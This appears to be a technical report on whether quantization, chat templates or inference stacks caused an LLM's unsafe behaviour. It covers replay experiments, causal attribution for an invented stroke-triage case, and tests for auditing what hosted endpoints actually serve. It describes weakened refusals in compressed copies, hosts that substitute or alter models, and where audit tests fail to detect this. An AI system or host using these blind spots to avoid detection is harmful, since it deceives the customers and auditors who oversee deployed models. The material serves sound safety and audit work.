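Other researchers have found effects on refusal ranging from almost none to a collapse. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama compressed with GPTQ, another method that uses sample text.

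Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 percentage points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's copy complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. Both results could be right, because Kadadekar measured refusal of harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreak prompts. Their copies were also made separately and would have different rounding errors. The method of counting refusals matters too. For one Mistral copy, Kadadekar's count based on typical refusal phrases differed by 65 points from a judge model's count. The two studies agree better about Q4_K_M, which changed the refusal rate, as scored by the judge model, by less than 3 points in all six of Kadadekar's models. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after the full set of safety checks.

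Sampling settings can make the effect of compression look larger than it is. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded 0.3% of the time on the original Llama-2-7B and 42.4% of the time on a 4-bit AWQ copy. But the copy was run with more random sampling, and the original's rate under those settings was already 29.8%. Under the same settings, the increase is about 13 points, which is still large.

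Chen and colleagues also tested compression methods that retrain the model. With one of these, the 4-bit Llama copy's rate reached 42.3% after training on ten ordinary conversations and 85.3% after training on ten harmful ones. Those figures reflect the retraining at least as much as the rounding.

Some apparent losses of safety come from copies that barely work. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 78% of harmful requests, up from 57%, but 42% of its replies were repetitive nonsense. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), an 8-bit Gemma copy scored as 100% unsafe on two tests because it produced only invalid or irrelevant text, and the researchers rightly left it out of their analysis. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*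 (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama after simple rounding to 4 bits of both its weights and the values it calculates as it runs. The model's score on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 63% to 38%, but its general ability fell just as far, so the lower score reflects a broken model and is little evidence about refusal in particular.

Most of Al Hakim and colleagues' other English results changed only slightly, but testing only in English would have missed larger losses in other languages. A GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 5 points lower than the original on safe answers in English, 8 points lower in Korean and 17 points lower in Arabic.

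Part of the disagreement also reflects real differences between models and behaviors. *Silent Alarm* (2026) found that 4-bit compression affected Qwen models of different sizes unevenly, while a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters held up well. Agnihotri and colleagues' 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B went along with deceptive requests 11 percentage points more often. On another test, it fulfilled harmful requests 4 points more often, but that difference was only 13 replies out of 300 and may be due to chance.

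### Published files that don't work

A provider that downloads a ready-made copy can't assume that it works. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested all 305 eligible files from 15 model lines in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Patodiya first gave each file 15 easy programming tasks, then gave a full set of 164 tasks to the files that failed badly even though a high-precision version of the same model had passed. Seven files solved six tasks or fewer, and all seven contained models of at most 4 billion parameters stored in formats labeled 2-bit or 3-bit.

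The broken files ran without crashing. Given a simple request for code, one produced a fluent introduction, the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, but no working code.

To find the cause, Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the developers' original weights, following the recipe indicated in each file's metadata. The weights in all five matched the published ones exactly, so the files weren't corrupted. Patodiya then changed one step for the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, using sample text to work out which rounding errors mattered most. Its scores rose from zero to between 76 and 113 of 164 tasks at three compression levels, but the change helped only a little at a fourth. A smaller model in the same family worked without this step, so the recipe alone doesn't predict a failure. Patodiya didn't rebuild the other two broken files, both from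 a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and the cause of their failures remains unknown.

In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya blamed defective conversion, based on a comparison of the broken files with copies that someone else had made by a different recipe. An investigator can easily make the same mistake. If a suspect copy differs from a good one in several ways, comparing them can't show which difference caused the failure.

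Two further files, from Hugging Face, scored poorly because they lacked a chat template and Ollama used a generic one, not because they were compressed. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101.

The first check takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card, but the Ollama library still offered the five rebuilt files unchanged two months after Patodiya's test. The check covers only programming, so a file that passes could still answer some requests that the tested model refuses.

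### What an inference provider can assume

An 8-bit copy is the safer default, since none of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change in overall rate after correction for the number of tests. But an inference provider should still test 8-bit copies, because Chen and colleagues' 8-bit Llama copy became about 9 points more compliant with harmful requests, and Al Hakim and colleagues' broken Gemma copy was also 8-bit.

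A 4-bit copy may not refuse everything the original refused, even if it scores well on benchmarks or someone else got good results with the same format. To check, the provider has to run the original and the copy on the same few hundred requests and count how many answers changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way, ideally with an 8-bit copy for comparison. With 400 prompts, Kaya estimated that Llama's refusal rate dropped by between 6 and 14 points, so a test of that size would probably miss a change of one or two points. Kaya ran the whole study on a single Apple computer in about 108 hours, so cost is a poor reason to skip such a test on a small model.

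Even if a provider keeps the weights at full precision, it may change the model's behavior by compressing the cache that holds intermediate results. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) covers 11 models of up to 72 billion parameters. In most of them, safety behavior collapsed at cache precisions where the model still predicted ordinary text almost normally. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) found no loss of accuracy beyond noise with its own 4-bit cache, but didn't test refusals.

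The developer may also have published the 4-bit copy, as K2-Horizon's developer did. A provider that runs such a copy as specified is serving the model as the developer released it, so harmful behavior that appears in the copy is a model fault.

Most of the detailed evidence on refusals comes from models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than leading open-weight models such as Reflection AI's Beam, which has 501 billion. These results don't show whether compression weakens refusals in large models as much as it did in Kadadekar's small ones, or at all.

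The hospital also can't learn from these studies whether compression harmed its patient. They mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, whereas the triage assistant misjudged how urgent a stroke was. Compression affects some abilities more than others, so someone would have to run the same emergency cases through both the 4-bit copy and the original weights.

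## Testing whether the weights or the stack caused the behavior

An investigator with the inference provider's records can make the hospital's comparison by replaying the recorded request repeatedly under known settings and counting how often the dangerous advice returns. This requires a reference implementation, a trusted way of running the original weights exactly as the developer specified. If the advice is as common on the reference implementation as on the provider's stack, the stack made no difference. If it is rarer, the investigator can undo the provider's changes one at a time, and then in combination, to see which ones matter.

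### What to preserve

The most important record is the fully assembled prompt, the exact sequence of tokens the model read. The hospital's log of the conversation can't replace it, because a template fault appears only in the assembled prompt. The investigator also needs the tokens the model produced, the sampling settings, the software versions, the type and number of chips, and a hash of the weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If even one byte changes, the code almost certainly changes too, so two companies can compare hashes to check whether their copies of the weights are identical.

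The provider should also keep the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran prompts and finished answers through a trusted implementation and checked whether each token matched the one that implementation would have picked with the same seed. More than 98% did. If an investigator rebuilds the provider's stack and far fewer tokens match the recorded answer, the rebuild is probably wrong, and there is no point in counting bad answers on it.

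Recording the random seed may not be enough to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored it, using a fixed script in place of a language model. The environment's tools failed at random, 5% or 20% of the time. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher one. This happened because the saved files didn't record how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. When that position was saved too, every copy matched the original run. Replays that agree with each other may therefore all be wrong in the same way, so the investigator has to compare them with the recorded run.

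### Why one replay is not enough

A stack that gives dangerous advice in one answer out of ten will pass a single rerun nine times out of ten. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of tokens, but the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

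The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. An inference engine adds up long lists of numbers, in an order that often depends on how many requests it is processing together. The server's load can therefore shift the scores slightly and change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied.

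The number and type of graphics chips can also change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought.

Batch-invariant computation prevents server load from changing a model's answers by always adding numbers in the same order, however many requests the server is handling. With it, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical, but a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, another open-source engine. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, objects that this approach slows down every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers. The delay matters to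 a busy provider but hardly to an investigator running a few hundred replays, who could also process requests one at a time. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model handling a single stream of requests with a fixed seed replays exactly.

Batch-invariant computation can make answers repeatable, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer on a different type of chip. It could also hide a fault that depends on server load, such as the bug that made Anthropic's servers drop the most likely token, so the investigator should also run the provider's original software with several batch sizes. If the seed never changes, 200 identical answers count as one observation, so estimating a rate requires a new seed for each replay. If the provider served the model at temperature zero, new seeds make no difference, and the investigator needs many similar emergency cases instead. Kaya's tests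 of 8-bit copies showed that one changed answer proves little.

### The triage case in numbers

Suppose the investigator replays the stroke patient's request 200 times on each of four versions of the stack, using the provider's temperature and a new seed each time. Before starting, the investigator writes down what counts as unsafe advice. A doctor then labels the answers without knowing which version produced them. These are the invented results:

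| Weights | Chat template | Unsafe answers in 200 replays | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Current | 3 | 1.5% |
| Original | Outdated | 8 | 4.0% |
| 4-bit copy | Current | 6 | 3.0% |
| 4-bit copy | Outdated | 21 | 10.5% |

The stack as served gave unsafe advice 9.0 percentage points more often than the model as specified. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance, is

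√(0.105 × 0.895/200 + 0.015 × 0.985/200) = 0.023, or 2.3 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 4.4 to 13.6 points. The whole interval is well above zero, so the provider's stack made the unsafe advice more frequent.

It is much harder to say which change was responsible. If the investigator starts from the stack as served, restoring only the template lowers the rate by 7.5 points, and restoring only the weights lowers it by 6.5. These add up to 14.0 points, but the total difference is only 9.0. If the investigator starts from the specified version instead, the old template alone adds 2.5 points and the 4-bit copy alone adds 1.5, which add up to only 4.0 of the 9.0 points.

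The missing 5.0 points are an interaction, an effect that appears only when both changes are present. Perhaps the old template garbles an instruction about strokes that the original weights usually still follow but the compressed copy often doesn't. But the interaction has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 10.8, and it could be due to chance. Neither change has a clear effect alone. The data show that the stack had an effect, but not how much of it came from the template and how much from the compressed copy. With about 550 replays of each version, the investigator would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size.

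Interactions may be common in practice. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulated automated payment systems whose messages sometimes arrived late, twice or not at all. In 27.8% of the episodes in which these faults affected the loss, the effects of repairing each fault alone didn't add up to the effect of repairing them all. In the hardest cases, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, so repairing only one didn't prevent it. Someone who tested only single repairs would have concluded that neither fault was responsible.

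The number of replays needed to test every combination grows quickly. Five changed layers give 32 versions, which takes 6,400 replays at 200 each. Sharma used fewer reruns by looking for the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss, trying single repairs first and then pairs. This took an average of 2.3 reruns per episode, compared with 280 for a full division among all the faults. But Sharma's payment programs always behaved the same way in the same situation, so one rerun was enough to test each set of repairs, whereas a language model would need hundreds.

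### Dividing the effect is a convention

If someone insists on dividing the 9.0 points, the usual tool is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. It takes every order in which the changes could have been made and averages what each change adds:

- Outdated template: (2.5 + 7.5) / 2 = 5.0 points
- 4-bit copy: (1.5 + 6.5) / 2 = 4.0 points

The shares now add up to 9.0. Shah tested this rule on a simulated failure that occurred only if two steps both went wrong. The rule gave those steps nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. Testing one step at a time had counted part of the effect twice.

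In the triage case, however, the rule gives half of the 5.0-point interaction to each change. No replay could show that this split is right, because the interaction exists only when both changes are present. A different rule might assign each change the points it added when the provider made it. If the provider compressed the weights first and let the template go out of date later, the template would get 7.5 points and the copy 1.5. Even the order of the Shapley shares has little evidence behind it, since the template's share is larger only because the template alone produced 8 unsafe answers and the copy alone produced 6.

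The division hardly matters here because the inference provider served both the copy and the template. It would matter if the software company had supplied the template and the two companies had to share the cost. They could agree to use the Shapley split, but they shouldn't present it as a finding from the replays.

### How likely is it that the stack caused this injury?

The patient's lawyer will want to know about one answer, not a rate. Of the 21 unsafe answers on the stack as served, about 3 would be expected from the model as specified. The other 18 are the excess, and their share is the excess fraction:

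(10.5 − 1.5) / 10.5 = 86%

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows when this figure can be read as the probability that an outcome wouldn't have happened without its supposed cause. The figure is exact only if the cause never prevents the outcome, which here means that the provider's changes never turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. That's doubtful, because Kaya's compressed copies changed answers in both directions. If the changes prevented one of the three unsafe answers expected without them, only two of the 21 unsafe answers would have happened anyway, and the stack caused the other 19, or 90%. If the changes prevented all three, the stack caused all 21, or 100%. So 86% is a lower bound.

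The bound is an estimate with a wide 95% interval, from about 53% to 96%, because the specified version gave only three unsafe answers. It is also valid only if the stack is the sole difference between the two groups of replays. If an investigator instead compared complaints from two hospitals that used different providers, differences between the hospitals' patients could make the excess fraction too high or too low.

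An average over many kinds of patient can also mislead. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. A treatment raises the risk of harm from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. Overall the risk falls from 45% to 25%, yet the treatment caused at least 60% of the harm among the people who received it. Similarly, a provider's changes could make the assistant safer on average and still be the likely cause of one patient's bad advice. The investigator should therefore replay the patient's own request, or very similar ones.

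The 86% figure is the probability that the stack caused the advice, not the injury. If doctors think prompt treatment would have had a 60% chance of preventing the injury, the probability that the stack caused the injury falls to about 51%, which barely meets the "more probable than not" test that some courts apply.

The remaining 1.5% appears even without the provider's changes, so it is a model fault. If a better instruction from the software company would reduce it, there is a deployment fault too. The investigator can check by adding an instruction to send every suspected stroke to a doctor and replaying the request. Because the rate is already so low, it would take more than 200 replays to tell whether the instruction helped.

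### Agents: finding the step that mattered

The triage assistant failed in a single answer. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, can make an early mistake that becomes visible only much later. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In one of its examples, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. They retrieved the right table at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when they overlooked the film Demon Slayer, and at step 19 they gave the answer as five instead of six.

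Reading the transcript is an unreliable way to find the failing step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could name that step. They were right for 43% to 52% of short transcripts, averaging 9 steps, and for 25% to 39% of longer ones, averaging 29. Deng and colleagues' method, which first maps how each step uses earlier ones, found the exact step in 49% to 53% of transcripts from the same collection. It reached 76% to 80% on a newer collection built by deliberately inserting errors. *VERSE* (2026) reports that a reader can identify the kind of failure far more reliably than the step.

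Replay gives better evidence. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored a simulated online shop to its state just before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with a proposed correction and let the agent continue from there five times. They also ran five continuations with the original action, because an agent may succeed on a second try by luck and an investigator could then wrongly credit the correction. When they picked steps at random and corrected nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. In one setup tested in *MASIF* (2026), the figure was 42.1%.

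A wrong diagnosis of a failed run can sound reasonable, but continuing the run with the proposed correction can show that it is wrong. In one of Canale and Soulis's failed runs, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43 of 44. Nine of the 13 models asked for a diagnosis chose that step. The task succeeded in four or five of five continuations with each of their rewritten emails, compared with one of five with the original. Another model chose step 42 and changed the amount of a refund. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

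Rerunning an agent from an early step also gives it a new chance at every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that if an early mistake changed a database, correcting only the text the agent sees leaves the database damaged. The investigator has to restore both, and should run the replay on copies of the tools so that it doesn't send real refunds or emails.

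These methods locate the step where the error occurred, but not the layer that caused it. To find the layer, the investigator can keep everything before that step unchanged and replay the step many times on both the provider's stack and the reference implementation. The investigator also needs to compare runs of the whole task on both, because small differences accumulate. Suppose the provider's stack raises the chance of a fatal mistake at each step from 0.1% to 0.5%. Over 60 steps, the chance of failure rises from about 6% to 26%, but 200 replays of any single step would probably not reveal the difference.

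Sharma shows that an investigator who varies only the agent's decisions can blame the agent for losses it didn't cause. In one simulated case, a customer's payment went through but the confirmation message was lost, so the agent passed the case to a person and the merchant lost $28. An investigator using this method would conclude that the agent should have shipped the goods at the start, when it had no evidence of payment. Across all the test cases, the method attributed to the agent $114,383 of losses that lost, late or duplicated messages had caused, because it cannot identify any other cause. For the same reason, an investigator who runs every replay on the provider's own stack will never find a stack fault.

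### When the logs are missing

Often the provider has deleted some of these records or never kept them. How much this matters depends on which ones are gone:

| Missing record | What replay can still show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | How often each version of the stack gives the advice | Whether this exact answer would come back |
| Assembled prompt | The rates for a prompt rebuilt from the product's logs and the template | Whether the model read something different that day |
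| Hash of the weights | Whether any copy the provider may have used raises the rate | Which copy produced the answer |
| Software versions and server load | Whether the current software raises the rate | Whether an old or load-dependent bug played a part |
| All of the provider's records | How often the original weights give the advice to a rebuilt prompt | Whether the stack contributed at all |

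Losing the seed does the least harm, because the investigator can still measure how often the behavior occurs. Losing the assembled prompt is worse, because a rebuilt version may leave out the error that caused the problem. New requests to the provider's endpoint can't replace the missing evidence, since they test the current stack, which the provider may have changed. With a closed model, only the developer or its cloud partner can run the reference implementation, so outsiders depend on their cooperation.

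Running the original weights is useful even if the provider kept no records. If the weights give the dangerous advice in 20 of 200 replays of the rebuilt prompt, a model fault is enough to explain what happened, though the stack may have made the advice more likely. If the weights never give it in 200 replays, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, and the cause is more likely to be the stack or a difference between the rebuilt prompt and the real one. The replays can't show which of these it was.

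Sometimes no further analysis can show whether the weights or the stack caused the behavior. Bajaj distinguishes failures that a company could have detected with a monitor it hadn't installed from those that no available signal can reveal. Similarly, if the surviving logs would look the same whether the provider had served the 4-bit copy or the original weights, nobody can use them to tell which it served. In the triage case, an investigator without the provider's records could report the model's own 1.5% rate, but not the 86%, because that figure depends on knowing which copy and template the provider used.

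## Checking what an inference provider served

If an inference provider won't share its records, an investigator can still send requests to its endpoint and compare the answers with those of a reference implementation. A software company can do the same before it chooses a host.

Even a host that serves the model correctly often words an answer differently, so the tests use many answers. Each test has a false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags a host that serves the model correctly, and a power, which is how often it flags one that doesn't.

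### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to the endpoint and the reference, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If both sources run the same model, an endpoint answer should resemble a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other. The test measures any departure from this:

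distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the endpoint − 2 × similarity between them

Suppose we compare only the first word of each answer. The reference model starts with "Go" in 80% of its answers and "Wait" in 20%, while the endpoint starts with "Go" in 60% and "Wait" in 40%. Two random answers from the reference match 68% of the time, two from the endpoint match 52% of the time, and one from each match 56% of the time. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if the models were identical.

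Real samples also differ by chance. To measure how much, the auditor can repeatedly mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance as large as the original distance, the test flags a difference.

In simulations with 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting copies that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. They then ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave different answers from Meta's weights, and some differed more than a different model would have.

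A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag a faithful host two or three times a year, so an auditor should repeat the test with new prompts before accusing a host.

### Ranking the host's tokens

The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, and it works with ordinary questions. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe these steps:

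1. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the endpoint once each, and generates 100 answers to every prompt with the reference.
2. The auditor runs every answer through the reference and notes each token's rank, where 1 is the token the reference considers most likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. Three tokens with ranks 1, 1 and 3 give (0 + 0 + 1.10) / 3 = 0.37.
3. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores. A score higher than 90 of them has a percentile of 0.9.
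4. A statistical test checks whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the same model as the reference, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the reference answers, so about ten of the 100 percentiles should be above 0.9. If 30 are, the endpoint too often uses words to which the reference model assigns low probability.

Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power when a host sends anywhere from none to all of its requests to an altered model, and averaged the results. The average power was between 85% and 90% against hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, 39% to 64% against 4-bit copies, and only 5% to 13% against 8-bit copies. Since the test allows 5% false alarms, it practically can't detect some 8-bit copies. This weakness matters because even an 8-bit copy isn't always as safe as the original.

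Zhu and colleagues also got misleading alarms from a real host, Hugging Face. Its endpoint for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted all the later characters by one position. The test that compares answers position by position raised an alarm in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the test raised an alarm in only 21% of trials.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

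Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues developed, removes most of the chance from the comparison. Engines such as vLLM pick a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can recreate this noise, add it to the reference's scores and calculate a gap for each token the host returned, where *T* is the temperature:

gap = (score + *T* × noise) of the verifier's best token − (score + *T* × noise) of the token the host returned

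The verifier's best token is the one with the highest total of score and noise. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the reference gives "wait" a score of 2.0 and "come" a score of 1.0. The seed adds noise of 0.1 to "wait" and 1.4 to "come", so the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and the verifier expects "come". The gap is 0 if the host returned "come" and 0.3 if it returned "wait". The host could return "wait" if its compressed copy gave that token a score of 2.5, for a total of 2.6.

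Rounding also causes occasional gaps, but they are usually small. On correctly configured stacks running Llama 3.1 8B, about 99.9% of tokens had a gap of at most 0.15. With a 4-bit copy, 1% of tokens had a gap above 1. The average gap over 300 output tokens separated 4-bit copies from correct ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation).

Smaller changes take more text to detect. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for an 8-bit cache. When they accepted several types of hardware as correct, they couldn't reliably use the average gap to tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one Qwen model, even with 10,000 tokens.

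The host has to accept a seed and use sampling code that the verifier knows. At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so the verifier can check whether the host picked the top-scoring token each time.

Karvonen and colleagues used this shortcut in November 2025 to audit five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about half a million tokens from each. For comparison, they ran the model themselves at 16 bits, with 8-bit weights, with an 8-bit cache and with 4-bit weights. Groq's endpoint fell between the 16-bit version and the one with the 8-bit cache, which fits its advertised precision. SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version, also as advertised. The endpoints from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.

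The researchers examined the answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra and found that both hosts used an older chat template with an older system prompt. This probably explained much of the divergence, though they didn't measure how much. They offered no specific explanation for Hyperbolic's divergence.

An investigator could also compare the endpoint's answers with those the original weights give under the old template. If they match much better than they did without the old template, the template explains most of the difference. In the triage case, the investigator would try the same four combinations of template and weights as in the replays to see which fits best. A good fit is only indirect evidence, since a different setup might fit equally well.

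| | Model equality testing | Rank-based test | Token-DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text needed from the endpoint | About 250 short answers | 100 short answers | A few hundred to several thousand tokens |
| What the auditor needs | Answers from a trusted source | The weights and 100 reference answers per prompt | The weights, and a shared seed or temperature zero |
| Can an outsider test a closed model? | Yes, with a trusted endpoint for comparison | No | No |
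| Main weakness | Harmless formatting can raise an alarm | It misses many 8-bit copies | Few outsiders can set the seed and know the sampling code |

### Newer tests and their error rates

Complete substitution happens, at least among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that about 46% of their endpoints failed an identity check, as reported in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026). One endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

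A host that replaces only some of its answers is harder to detect, because honest hosts also differ in their default settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. The test measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model and finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks most normal. It then counts the answers that are still extreme and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 acceptable configurations.

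The new test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared honest. The researchers had judged them honest from their documentation and a short check of their settings, so nobody had confirmed which weights they ran. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, or about 20 out of 200, the new test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Model equality testing and the rank-based test caught none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on when they had to allow for the same configurations. But with typical user settings, the new test never detected a 10% share of answers from an older Qwen model of the same size, served by the model's own developer.

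*API-TAIL* is better suited to catching a swapped model than a stack fault. Its acceptable configurations include added system prompts and different precisions, the kinds of change that may have harmed the stroke patient. An endpoint could therefore pass this test and still have the fault the hospital is looking for.

IRIS, a test by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't require the model's weights. Models have characteristic biases when they produce random digits or strings, so IRIS requests these from an endpoint and compares them with those from a trusted endpoint. In a simulation with 17 commercial and open models, a model other than the one requested wrote 30% of the answers. IRIS detected this 85% of the time from 80 requests, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These rates cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to tell apart. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related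 models.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false accusations if cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hosts replace 30% of their answers. At these rates, the test would catch 42 or 43 of them and wrongly flag about 16 honest hosts, so more than a quarter of its alarms would be false.

Other tests identify a model by different kinds of behavior. *KBF* (2026) uses facts at the limits of a model's knowledge. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a model a fixed set of situations and compares how often it chooses each tool. This comparison could matter for agents, since a faulty template can break tool calls while ordinary conversation still looks normal.

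### Published ratings of hosts

Customers who can't run an audit may be able to look up one that someone else has run. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) rates 78 endpoints from 33 companies. It compares each endpoint's token probabilities on 1,024 prompts with a reference and converts the difference into a score out of 100. It labels an endpoint "faithful" at 99.5 or above, "drifted" from 95 up to 99.5, and "quantized or modified" below 95.

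For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, 13 endpoints listed as 16-bit had an average rating of 99.7, while six 8-bit or "Turbo" endpoints averaged 92.1. The six also averaged 9 points lower on a mathematics competition. So the rating can separate these groups, but the hosts had already sold the six under names such as "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8", which makes the result weaker evidence that the rating would detect compression that a host hides completely.

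The choice of reference is another problem. For gpt-oss-120B, Token Arena used Cerebras's endpoint as the standard, rather than the developer's own. Karvonen and colleagues had found that Cerebras served another model with an outdated template. Its gpt-oss-120B endpoint may have been correct, but if it wasn't, a host that served the model correctly would get a lower score for differing from it.

Such ratings also leave out a lot of what customers experience. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that hosts of the same open-weight model differed in speed, error handling and the amount of text they accepted. Their data, from late 2025, came from AI Ping, a routing service that their own company runs. They didn't test whether the weights matched, but a host with the right weights could still harm a patient if it cut off the start of a long medical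 history.

### A difference may be harmless

Hosts of the same open-weight model usually differ in some way. Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare such hosts and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model by sending each of 12 prompts 50 times. All six differed from the official endpoint, while the same test found no difference when the endpoint was compared with itself. They point out that text alone can't prove which part of a stack changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose.

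They also found little connection between how far a host diverged and how well it answered graduate-level science questions. Long tasks may be more sensitive to divergence. On DigitalOcean's endpoint, which had the largest occasional deviations, the success rate on command-line tasks fell from 82.6% in the quarter of tasks with the least exposure to the model to 13.6% in the quarter with the most. But long tasks tend to be harder on any host, and the gap between this endpoint and the comparison endpoint didn't grow steadily with exposure, so the cause of the drop is still unclear.

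An endpoint's average can look normal even when some of its runs deviate widely. In a typical run, StreamLake's endpoint deviated even less than the official one, but its worst runs deviated considerably more. An auditor who tested it only once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

A small difference can also be dangerous, as it was in some of Kadadekar's compressed models. An auditor can learn whether an endpoint gives dangerous medical advice more often than the reference only by comparing the two on emergency cases. A host may also treat audits differently from ordinary traffic, so a clean result covers only the requests the auditor sent.

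### Proving what ran on the day of the incident

If the inference provider replaced the outdated template a week after the stroke patient's injury, its endpoint could pass every one of these tests.

Saved answers can help show what a provider served in the past. Model equality testing can compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, so a software company that collected a sample every week could tell roughly when the endpoint changed. Token-DiFR can check an old answer if somebody kept the exact tokens and the seed, or if the provider used temperature zero. But a single short answer may contain too little text for a firm result.

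It would be better for the provider to create evidence with every answer, such as a signed and dated record of everything needed for a replay. The provider signs the record with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. The customer should keep a copy, because otherwise the provider could delete the record or sign a new one. If the prompt contains medical details, the public part of the record can hold just a hash of the prompt while the hospital keeps the text.

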